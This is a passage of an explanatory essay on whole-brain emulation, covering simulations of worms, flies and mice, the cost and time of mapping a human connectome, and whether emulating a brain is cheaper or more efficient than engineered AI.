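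The neurons are less detailed than the number of compartments suggests. Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the simulator's makers, describes them as "perisomatic", meaning that the active ion channels sit around the cell body and the dendrites only conduct signals passively. The simulation therefore leaves out dendritic spikes, which the highest estimates of the brain's computation depend on. The wiring is also approximate, because the atlas it is based on records which regions send fibres to which, but not how individual cells connect.

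Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that the mouse model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and that adding these would require far more data than anyone has. He also thinks that a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku, so the mouse model is limited by data rather than computing power.

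| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | Simplified spiking neurons | 27 processors | 4.32 million |
| IBM, cat-sized cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point neurons | 147,456 processors | 643 if neurons average one spike a second |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Very simple point neurons | 1.6 million cores | 1,542 |
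| K computer, about 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point neurons | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | 18,432 nodes | Not reported |
| Blue Brain, cortex | 10 million | Not reported | Multi-compartment | 270-kilowatt supercomputer | About 30,000 |
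| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 145,728 nodes | At most 32 |

None of these models has held a conversation, recognised a face or learned a task. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence will appear once a simulation has enough neurons, since IBM's had six times as many as a person. It is only weak evidence against emulation, because a real brain wouldn't think either if its synapses were set to roughly plausible values.

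### Worms and flies

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. The diagram shows which cells connect but not how strongly, so modellers have to find the strengths another way. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in Beijing presented BAAIWorm, which models 136 of the neurons, each divided into multiple compartments. The team adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of model neurons rose and fell together as it does in recordings of real worms. They then linked the network to a simulated body in a simulated fluid, and the body wriggles towards food in a zigzag, much as a real worm does. This is a good result, but it came nearly four decades after the wiring diagram and covers one behaviour and fewer than half of the neurons.

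Philip Shiu and colleagues took a simpler approach to the fruit fly in the same year. Their model has more than 125,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, all with identical properties. The team made each connection's strength proportional to the number of synapses it has in the connectome. They used predictions of each neuron's transmitter to set whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. They then had only one number to choose, which scales all the connections at once.

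When researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. The model also predicted which neurons in between would matter, and experiments on live flies confirmed many of those predictions. So wiring alone can explain a lot about a short path from a sense to a muscle. It probably explains less about anything that depends on hunger, memory or mood, because the model's neurons are silent until stimulated and its synapses never change.

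In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body. Its video shows the fly walking, grooming itself and feeding, and the company presented the system as the first embodied whole-brain emulation with several behaviours. In the brain model, the wiring determines which output neurons fire when the fly tastes sugar or gets dust on its antennae. But the leg movements came from controllers in the body model. They couldn't have come from the wiring, because the map covers only the brain, and the neurons that coordinate a fly's legs are in the nerve cord, below the neck.

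It is therefore hard to tell from the video how much the connectome contributed. A few lines of code that extended the proboscis on contact with sugar would look the same. One test would be to scramble the connections in the brain model and see which behaviours disappear.

The 2026 map of a male fly's central nervous system should help, because it includes the nerve cord as well as the brain, about 166,000 neurons in all. A modeller could follow a signal from the eye to the motor neurons of a leg instead of relying on the ready-made walking program. The model would still need the right synapse strengths, realistic muscles, and feedback from sensors in the legs.

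The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the young zebrafish in three to eight years, and of the human brain in a few decades. The forecast for the fly and zebrafish looks optimistic given the history of attempts to emulate the worm, although the tools for recording neurons are now far better.

### Testing a model against a living brain

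A film of a walking fly is easy to like and hard to grade. ZAPBench, the zebrafish benchmark, provides a score instead. Its makers recorded one fish for about two hours while showing it different visual scenes, and they grade a model's forecasts by their average error:

error = (1/NT) Σ |predicted − recorded|

where N is the number of neurons and T the number of time steps. To be of any use, the model has to beat simple guesses, such as each neuron's average activity. One of the nine sets of conditions is missing from the training data, so the benchmark also tests whether a model can handle something new.

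The score measures prediction, though, and a model can predict well without containing anything like a brain. One of the strongest entrants, a simulation in the strict sense, treats the recording as a three-dimensional film and forecasts the next frames without information about which neurons connect. Researchers are also mapping the wiring of the same fish, so they can check whether knowing the connections improves the forecasts.

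Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still lacks standard criteria for judging an emulation. Besides testing whether a model predicts neural activity, they want researchers to put it in a body and to compare its response with the animal's when an experimenter interferes with particular neurons.

### More unknowns than measurements

Such interference matters because passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters. Suppose neurons X and Y both excite neuron Z and always fire together. If Z's voltage rises by 4 millivolts each time, X might contribute 3 and Y 1, or the other way round. More passive recording won't show which is right, but an experimenter who silences Y will know after one trial.

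This problem is extreme in human-scale models. Lu and colleagues' model has 49.5 trillion parameters, while a scan that measures 24,000 voxels every 0.8 seconds yields about 18 million numbers in ten minutes, or one for every 2.8 million parameters. The team therefore assumed that the synapse strengths of neurons of the same type in the same voxel follow a shared distribution, and estimated that distribution. This is a sensible way to fit a scan, but it can't recover what a particular person knows, because knowledge depends on how one synapse differs from its neighbours.

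Recordings from animals are better but still incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues report that calcium imaging now covers nearly the whole brain of a young zebrafish, but it is too slow to pick out every spike. Voltage imaging can resolve single spikes, but only in tens of thousands of neurons. No method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers have also very rarely obtained both recordings and a wiring map from the same animal, and the maps usually don't show which receptors and ion channels each cell has.

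More computing won't make up for the shortage of neural recordings. A single GPU can already simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, so a modeller could try thousands of parameter settings for a fly, but would have no good way to tell which was right. The shortage will last longer for mice and people, because researchers will probably be able to map their brains well before they can record every neuron in them. Schons therefore hopes to predict activity from structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

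In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, which it will collect over five years. Private donors are funding the project, and the university won't disclose the amount. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and what scientists would learn from it.

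If the aim is to copy a brain, there is good reason to doubt that the project will succeed. It will use functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen and lags several seconds behind the neurons, and even a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of them. It will also use magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and can follow changes within milliseconds but only roughly locate them. Many different patterns of spikes would produce the same scan. The trained model might still predict scans well enough to help people study disease, but it would reproduce the scanner's measurements, not the neurons that caused them.

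## What it would cost to map a human brain

Brain scanners that work on living people can't image individual synapses. Researchers can map synapses only by taking a dead brain apart, and nobody has yet mapped a mammal's whole brain this way.

To map a brain, researchers preserve its structure with chemicals, cut it into slices, image every slice, trace each neuron from one image to the next, and correct the tracing errors. Synapses are a few hundred nanometres across, but the thinnest axons are only about 50. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore give 10 to 20 nanometres as the usual voxel size, while *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) allows a few tens. The number of voxels is inversely proportional to the cube of their width, so going from 10 to 25 nanometres would cut the data almost 16-fold, but the thinnest axons would then be only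 two voxels wide.

To trace an axon one millimetre long, software must follow it through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If it goes wrong on one image in 50,000 on average, it will follow only about 37 per cent of such axons to the end. Its errors either split one neuron in two or join two into one. People then have to correct them by hand, a step called proofreading.

The 2024 map of a female fly's brain began with 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Proofreading one fly brain takes tens of person-years, according to *Probe-EM* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that for the more recent map of a male fly, Google's software filled in the gaps between blocks of tissue and then followed the cell membranes through the whole volume. Google Research's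 *A connectomics milestone* calls the male fly's map the largest brain map to date.

### Electrons or light

Nearly all synapse-level maps come from electron microscopes, which resolve much finer detail than such maps require. The fastest ones scan with 91 beams at once and average 100 to 200 million voxels a second over long runs. An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, plus about as much again for three to five years of maintenance.

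Electron microscopes show a cell's shape but very little of its chemistry. Two synapses can look alike but have different receptors, so a modeller can't tell how strongly or for how long each one affects the next neuron. Researchers can tag proteins to make them visible under an electron microscope, but only one or two kinds in each slice.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer detail. Such a microscope can't separate features less than about 250 nanometres apart. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, details that were 16 nanometres apart are about 250 nanometres apart, which is far enough for the microscope to separate them.

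With light microscopy, researchers can also label chosen proteins using fluorescent antibodies that stick to them. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used a method called LICONN to trace neurons in expanded mouse cortex and label which synapses excite and which inhibit. They could also see gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopy usually misses. Another team labelled more than 20 proteins in one sample by repeatedly staining, imaging and washing it. Each round adds to the cost of imaging, though the LICONN team also trained software to predict some labels from the cells' shapes alone.

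### The cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. The whole worm map cost only about $5 million because the worm has so few neurons. Mapping the zebrafish's 100,000 neurons at $100 each would cost $10 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the same research, extrapolates the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion.

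That projection looks optimistic, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. Correcting just the nearby part of one axon from a mouse's pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, takes about 40 hours. At $10 an hour, that is $400, four times the full cost of mapping a zebrafish neuron.

### A mouse for $10 billion or $100 million

*Scaling connectomics* (2023), from the British research charity Wellcome, gives the standard estimate of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. The breakdown below combines figures from Schons and E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping methods.

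| Stage | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging with 20 electron microscopes | $200 million to $300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons | About $800 million | 2 years |
| Correcting errors by hand | $7 billion to $21 billion | 7 to 15 years |

Correction accounts for 86 to 95 per cent of the total cost, and Wellcome estimates that the work would take about 100,000 person-years. Schons now thinks a team could map the whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, 80 to 220 times less than that total. Expansion microscopy would replace the expensive electron microscopes, and two other advances would reduce the need for correction.

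PATHFINDER is an AI system that proposes many ways of joining fragments of neurons, then checks whether each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. Januszewski, Templier and colleagues report in *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* that the system lets people proofread up to 84 times as much tissue in the same time. Dividing Wellcome's correction cost by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million. Even in the best case, correction would use up most of Schons's budget unless something else reduced the cost further.

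Protein barcodes might do that. E11 Bio's PRISM method uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random subset of a set of 18 proteins. Each protein is either present or absent, so there are 2^18, or about 262,000, possible codes. If the software loses an axon at a damaged slice, it can look for the same code hundreds of micrometres further on. In tests, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with single-colour labels.

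None of these methods has worked on anything close to a whole mouse brain, which has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. LICONN's main sample was 1/500,000 of that volume, and PRISM's was 1/50,000. PRISM's viruses also have to reach nearly every neuron, and one of the better viruses injected into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. Januszewski and colleagues tested PATHFINDER only on electron microscope images of a single piece of mouse cortex, so it may not do as well on expanded tissue. By comparison, electron microscopy has covered whole fly brains and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, though people have proofread only about 2 per cent of the neurons in the mouse sample.

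The gains from other correction tools vary. *Probe-EM* reports cutting manual time by a third. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) used the male fly map in *Autoproof* to show that software could deliver 90 per cent of the value of one proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost.

Connectome-seq maps connections between neurons without tracing them. It gives each neuron an RNA barcode, carries copies to the neuron's synapses, and sequences those copies to see which barcodes ended up together. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* reports that the method has mapped just over 1,000 mouse neurons.

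Schons's $100 million is therefore better read as a target than as a price. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* budgets $1 billion for a mouse connectome, which seems a safer guess.

### From a mouse to a person

At 10 nanometres per voxel, a mouse brain contains 5 × 10^17 voxels. A microscope that images 200 million a second would need about 80 years, or 20 microscopes would need four. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, 2,400 times as much:

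80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

This puts the cost at roughly $100 billion if each microscope-year costs about $530,000, for example if a machine and five years of maintenance together cost $2.6 million. That is cheap for the fastest microscopes. If each one cost $10 million, plus another $10 million for maintenance, the total would be $760 billion. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging cost by 2,400 gives $480 billion to $720 billion. The $100 billion estimate makes sense only if mass production brings down the price of microscopes.

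Expansion microscopy has been slower so far. LICONN used an ordinary light microscope and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. A newer microscope design called ExA-SPIM captures 56 times as many voxels per second, which would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in one year would require 16,000 of these microscopes, which would cost $4 billion at $250,000 each.

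Nobody has yet combined LICONN's sample preparation with ExA-SPIM's speed. ExA-SPIM has imaged whole mouse brains in a day per colour, but its best resolution is about 250 nanometres, more than ten times too coarse. The $4 billion pays for only one round of staining. Four rounds would take four years or require four times as many microscopes.

Preparing the tissue would cost extra. Cutting a human brain into one-millimetre cubes gives 1.2 million pieces. If each piece needs an hour and a half of handling, the work would take about 900 people a year. This estimate also assumes that the chemistry works on pieces this thick, whereas current protocols usually start with slices 50 to 70 micrometres thick.

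The images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, around 15 per cent of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. The best compression so far, 128-fold, would reduce that to 19 exabytes. Renting that much storage at $20 per terabyte a month would cost $4.5 billion a year, more than the microscopes would cost, though buying the storage hardware should be much cheaper.

Neither the $100 billion nor the $4 billion estimate includes correcting errors in the map. Scaling up from the mouse brain at PATHFINDER's best rate puts the cost of correction alone at $200 billion to $600 billion. In the largest human sample so far, a cubic millimetre of cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that speed, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million people working for a year. Mapping a human brain for anything near $4 billion would therefore require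 software that makes almost no mistakes or corrects nearly all of them itself.

### Measuring how neurons change

An emulation that can learn also needs rules for how each type of neuron changes. To find them, researchers could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a known way, chemically preserve them after a set time, and measure the molecules inside. Each measurement would cost perhaps $30 to $100. Because preserving the cells kills them, tracking a change over a day would require new cells for every time point.

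Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. If researchers tested 1,000 types of neuron, each in 10 starting states, with 10 patterns of input and at 10 time points, they would need a million measurements, at a cost of about $100 million including equipment. If the results also depend on two signalling chemicals, each tested at 10 concentrations, the number rises to 100 million and the cost to $5 billion to $10 billion. Measuring the rules would then cost more than the $4 billion of microscopes, although researchers might have to do it only once for the species.

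Simulating a synapse's molecules would avoid killing cells and show every moment of the change. But each simulated measurement would currently cost roughly $20,000 to $2 million.

Electron microscopy needs dead tissue, so it can't keep a copy up to date with a living person. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* covers a review that proposes combining exact maps of small regions with statistical estimates and MRI scans. That would be far cheaper than mapping every synapse but, like Lu and colleagues' model, it couldn't recover what a particular person knows.

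### Emulation or AGI first

In 2014 Sandberg built a model that drew dates for progress in computing, scanning and neuroscience at random from plausible ranges. Assuming human emulation arrives at all, its median date was 2059, and half the results fell between 2047 and 2074. Schons expects human emulation in the next few decades. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that a human project costing $10 billion or more could be realistic in about a decade or later.

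In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

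Those dates are only about ten years before Sandberg's median, and all of them are very uncertain. But the institute asked about something harder than AGI as defined here, which only has to perform about as well as people do, and the panel answered before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AGI therefore looks likely to come well before human emulation. If AGI arrived unexpectedly early, it would probably bring emulation forward too by doing much of the work, but emulation would still come after AGI.

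### What AI could speed up

Tracing and correction would benefit most from AI. A model trained on more than 700,000 expert decisions about flies, fish, mice and people already makes proofreading decisions as accurately as humans do. AI could also plan experiments, design faster microscopes and run the robots that handle the tissue.

It couldn't much shorten the time that chemistry and biology take. In expansion microscopy, the gel usually has to set more than once, for about 12 hours each time, and preparing a sample takes four or five days in all. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature. More microscopes would shorten the scan, but finishing in three months instead of a year would require 64,000 of them. Manufacturers currently make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year.

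Scanning also destroys the brain, so if researchers discovered afterwards that they hadn't labeled an important protein, they couldn't go back and measure it. They would therefore want to map and emulate at least one mouse before starting on a person. Even if AI did all the thinking and every stage worked the first time, growing the neurons, testing the method on a mouse and scanning a human brain would probably take at least six months, and more likely over a year.

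## Whether copying biology is an efficient way to get intelligence

Even if a brain scan and the rules of plasticity were free, running the emulation would still cost money, as would running an engineered AI that did the same job. Which is cheaper depends on how much of a brain's activity is thinking and how much only maintains the brain.

### Simulating the parts or running the program

Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that a laptop can multiply two numbers in two ways. Its processor can multiply them directly, which takes a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated chip multiply them. The simulation takes orders of magnitude longer because the laptop has to track thousands of transistors and wires throughout the calculation.

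In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. A program called DICE recreates the arcade machines of the early 1970s from their circuits, including Pong, the 1972 game in which two players bat a ball back and forth. In 2011 DICE needed a 3-gigahertz processor to show 5 to 10 frames of Pong a second, according to an article discussed in the MetaFilter thread *The world of perfect video game emulation* (2011). To match the real game's rate of about 60 frames a second, DICE would need 18 to 36 billion processor cycles a second. A program that only moves a ball and two paddles might need 1,000 operations a frame, or 60,000 a second, which is several hundred thousand times fewer.

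Emulation General Wiki reports that a mid-range gaming PC can run DICE at full speed, and Libretro's *DICE*, the manual for a newer version, lists the hardware requirements as minimal. Byrnes's conclusion from the article that no computer could run Pong this way in real time is therefore out of date. The wiki also describes DICE as modelling logic components, which usually contain several transistors each, so a true transistor-level simulation would be slower. Faster computers have made this kind of simulation practical, but it is still just as wasteful.

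Simulating a machine's parts is wasteful because the computation required is roughly the number of parts times the number of updates each part needs, however simple the machine's task. A program that does the task directly only has to compute the steps of the task.

Copying the parts does work, though. The Visual6502 group removed the casing from the processor of an old Atari console, photographed the silicon, and traced its 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. A simulation based on this map, in effect a connectome of the chip, could run the console's games. The simulation generated about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second to imitate a machine with 128 bytes of working memory. The group had an advantage that brain emulators lack, because engineers know exactly how a transistor behaves.

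An emulated brain would waste the most computation on tasks that evolution never prepared it for, such as sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person an hour. Sandberg suspects that someone could wire neurons together to sort a list quickly, but human thinking happens at a higher and more general level, where each action takes seconds. An emulation would reproduce this slowness. At 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the event-driven figure, an emulated person would use about 10^21 operations in that hour. A good sorting program, which a sensible emulated person would use instead, needs about 10,000 comparisons.

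These examples all depend on someone knowing what the program is. Tyler notes that a brain has no natural division between its program and the machine that runs it. Pong had no such division either, because its rules were wired into a circuit with no processor or software. Programmers could still rewrite it because anyone can see what the game does, whereas nobody can tell what the cortex computes by watching it. Byrnes guesses that an engineer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could run it with perhaps 100 times less computation than simulating the neurons takes, but he admits that he has no justification for the number.

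### What an engineer can ignore

Some of what a brain does results from what it is made of. For example, its cells need energy to stay alive, whereas a flash drive keeps its contents with the power off. According to figures Sandberg cites, keeping neurons and glial cells at their resting voltage uses 38 per cent of the brain's energy, compared with 13 per cent for spikes.

Brains also have to build themselves while already in use. An axon has to grow to its target through living tissue. Evolution could never start over with a better layout, but an engineer can redesign the whole machine between versions.

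Axons are also slow. They carry signals at about 1 to 100 metres a second, while the cables between chips carry them around a million times faster than the fastest axon. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum is a workaround for this delay. If he is right, faster wiring would make the work of about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons unnecessary. An event-driven emulation would use roughly three-quarters of its arithmetic to simulate the cerebellum, but a much smaller share of its memory, because most cerebellar neurons have few synapses.

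The fourth constraint is that synapses learn only from the signals that reach them. The visual cortex therefore can't share one filter across the whole image as a convolutional network does, and hundreds of thousands of small patches may each have to learn to detect the same edges.

Together, these constraints may make the brain very inefficient at storing knowledge. Byrnes compared the cortex with language models and estimated that an adult remembers at most about 10 gigabytes. He later raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Even that is less than a hundredth of a bit per synapse. An emulation that can learn needs about 5 petabytes to hold its synapses, which is 50,000 times as much as Byrnes's higher estimate.

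But the extra synapses may have a purpose. Jacob Cannell, in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that compact storage takes more computation to use. A language model uses nearly all its parameters for every word, while a brain can leave most of its synapses idle. Byrnes has also come to think that spare capacity helps with learning, because it lets a brain keep track of many unlikely ideas in case one turns out to be true.

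When people propose better ways to organise intelligence, Byrnes usually finds that the brain already does it that way or does it better. He reckons that dropping irrelevant jobs such as smell would save a factor of about two, and he expects most of the savings to come from running the same algorithm on hardware that suits it better. In 2023 he gave a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC would be enough to run an AGI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, a few years after people learned how to make AGI. He wrote that the most likely way for him to be badly wrong is that researchers miss some principle the brain uses to save computation and have to make up for it with more chips. That would be a good reason to study the brain's principles, but not to copy its cells.

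Chess shows how much smaller than a human brain a system can be once people know what a task requires. Paul Christiano said in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play far better than any human. Byrnes checked this roughly and found that a superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano added that doing science clearly makes better use of a human brain than playing chess does, but that nobody knew how much better.

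### One neuron and a deep network

The best evidence for the opposing view is that Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to imitate one cortical neuron. If a single cell does as much computation as a deep network, biology may be more efficient than silicon.

A neuron uses about 60 million times less power than the network that imitates it. The brain uses 20 watts, shared among 86 billion neurons, or about 0.23 billionths of a watt each. The network needs around 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which would take an H100 chip about 14 thousandths of a watt at peak efficiency.

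Brains and computers are both inefficient at imitating each other. A person needs several minutes with pencil and paper to multiply two seven-digit numbers, which a chip does in one operation. The effort needed to imitate an operation is therefore a poor measure of how complex the operation is.

The brain may also use only a little of the neuron's complexity. Byrnes cites a theory of what dendritic spikes do in the cortex, which he sums up as "just some ANDs and ORs". A branch might respond only if several particular inputs arrive together (an AND), and the cell might fire if any one of its branches responds (an OR). A computer could do that with less than one FLOP per incoming spike. Byrnes strongly suspects that dendrites do other things as well, so this is only a possible answer.

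The result matters most to people who want an emulation faithful down to the cell, because they have to reproduce the neuron's complexity whether or not the brain uses it. AI designers can train networks to find out whether artificial units with active branches help, without modelling any particular cell.

### The price of a day's work

Nobody can rent an emulation, but its hardware has a price. Take one that needs 20,000 H100s, which assumes that the operators can delete most of the synapses and still have a working mind. At $2 an hour for each chip, one day costs

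20,000 × 24 × $2 = $960,000

If the emulated person works for eight hours and the operators then save the state and switch it off, the working day costs $320,000.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a well-defined answer. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first only because the human solutions contained errors.

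| Who does the calculation | Cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Under $3 |
| A human expert, eight hours at $200 an hour | $1,600 |
| An emulated expert, eight hours | $320,000 |

So the emulation costs 200 times as much as the person it copies, and more than 100,000 times as much as the AI.

The comparison makes the AI look better than it is in some ways. Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning would have counted. Someone else had also chosen the questions and made them precise, which is a large part of a physicist's work. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models problems that changed the conditions of published results and asked what followed. Without outside help, the models solved between 19 and 74 per cent of them completely. Tools helped most of the models, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained.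 An emulated physicist would presumably choose better questions and still remember its mistakes a month later.

The prices also exclude the costs of training the AI and scanning the brain, but the gap is so wide that these corrections hardly matter for this kind of task. If the AI needed 100 attempts and an expert spent a full day checking them, the total would be about $1,900.

The same 20,000 chips could run about 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, assuming 8 to 16 chips for each. According to one forecast, the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. That would be enough to run 2,000 emulations if the chips were used for nothing else.

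Hardware will get cheaper. If computing per dollar grew by 40 per cent a year, the cost of running the emulation would fall to the human expert's $200 an hour in about 16 years. But AI also gets cheaper as developers find better algorithms, and they can't change an emulation's algorithm much without making it less of a copy.

### What it takes to learn

Brains do much better when the comparison is about learning. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations. The brain therefore seems to use up to about 100 times fewer operations. But with Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain's total could be anywhere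 from 10^22 to 10^26, so the difference might disappear.

The gap in data is much larger. A child typically hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than 100,000 times as much text. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, but children born blind still learn to speak fluently.

The brain also uses far less energy than a large AI training run. At 20 watts, it uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 10^9 seconds, which would cost $560 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would use at least 19 million kilowatt-hours on H100s at peak efficiency, and several times more in practice.

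Byrnes mostly rejects the objection that this comparison is unfair to AI because evolution had already trained the brain over hundreds of millions of years. He thinks evolution supplied a learning algorithm and some well-chosen settings, which a small team of programmers could find by trial and error. If he is wrong, the true amount of training behind the brain is enormous, but a copy would benefit from that training without having to repeat it.

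Another explanation is that the brain makes up for a shortage of data by being large. A common rule of thumb is that language models make the best use of a fixed amount of training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, the equivalent is 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take about 20 million years to hear at three per second. Because a lifetime provides far less data, evolution may have produced a large network that learns a lot from each example. Engineers could also use larger networks when data is scarce. Byrnes thinks this explanation has some merit but doubts that it is the main one, partly because the cortex probably learns by different rules from a language model.

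The brain's ability to learn from little data matters little for grammar, since the internet has plenty of text, but it matters a great deal for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen or an assistant learning one office's habits from a few weeks of work. AI companies can also train a model once and run many copies of it. If 100,000 copies run at once, each one's share of 10^26 training operations is 10^21, a thousandth of what the brain used.

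An emulation could be copied as well, and an emulation of a scanned adult would already be educated, but a generic one would have to grow up first. Twenty years at 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s comes to 2 × 10^26 operations, more than most of those Claude models needed, and renting the chips would cost about $7 billion. The emulation would learn from as few words as a child does, but use as much computation as a leading AI model. To learn from that little data without using that much computation, someone would have to extract the brain's learning rule and use it without emulating the rest of the brain.

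### Pruning, speeding up and distilling

Supporters of emulation can reply that the first version would be the least efficient, and that once it worked, its operators could look for parts to remove. But the estimate of 20,000 chips already assumes heavy pruning of the synapses, and a more aggressively pruned version with 10,000 chips would still cost $20,000 an hour, 100 times the human expert's rate.

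Another problem with pruning is that a pruned brain might pass every test for a week and then fail at something nobody had thought to check. Video game emulators can fail this way. In the 1990s, an emulator could play old Nintendo games on a 25-megahertz processor, but a very accurate one may need 3 gigahertz, according to Ars Technica's *Accuracy takes power* (2011), written by the developer of an accurate emulator. Most games seem to run fine on the less accurate emulators. *Speedy Gonzales* does too until stage 6-1, which the player may take hours to reach and can't save before. There the player has to press a switch, and the game freezes unless the emulator reproduces a rare quirk of the hardware.

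An emulated expert could work faster than any living one. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan to copy human researchers before 2040, given unlimited funding, and run them at high speed so that AI safety research can keep up with AI. With 20,000 chips, a detailed emulation could probably reach about five times human speed. At that speed, each step of the model must finish in 20 microseconds, and the neuron calculations take about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, each step would have only 10 microseconds, less than those calculations need. More chips would help up to a point, at a higher price. At 100 times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back.

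Distillation could save far more computation. Engineers already use it to shrink AI models, by training a small network (the student) to give the same outputs as a large one (the teacher). With an emulation as the teacher, they could record the spikes entering and leaving each brain region and train an ordinary network to replace that region. If Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is enough and the student could be made that efficient, it would need about 300 times less computation than the event-driven emulation. It might then run on a few chips for a few dollars an hour, which is cheaper than hiring the person.

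Nobody knows whether this would work. Copying the next few seconds of someone's behaviour seems feasible, because a running emulation produces around 10^11 spikes a second to learn from. Copying how the person's beliefs and memories change over a year is harder, since the teacher may have to live through many different years to provide the examples, each costing $350 million in chips. Making a copy of a person live through those years to produce training data is also hard to defend if the copy can suffer. If Byrnes is right about spare capacity, compression could leave a small student with most of what the person knew but less ability to learn more.

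A distilled emulation would also have to compete with engineered AI, which people can distil too. In a comment on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Cannell observes that a network trained on captioned pictures is already partly a distillation of the human visual system, because sighted people wrote the captions. By the same reasoning, a language model is partly distilled from everyone who wrote its training text. It cost far less than scanning a brain, and its designers could leave out abilities it didn't need, such as smell. The more an emulation's operators prune and distil it, the more it resembles such a model, and the harder it is to justify the scan.

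### When the detail is worth paying for

Some tasks require modeling the biology. An anxiety drug acts on particular receptors, so a model without receptors can't predict its effects. Testing the drug on an emulated brain for a week would cost about $7 million for the chips, which is less than a large clinical trial often costs. That would be good value if the emulation's predictions were reliable, though for many diseases a detailed model of one small region might be enough.

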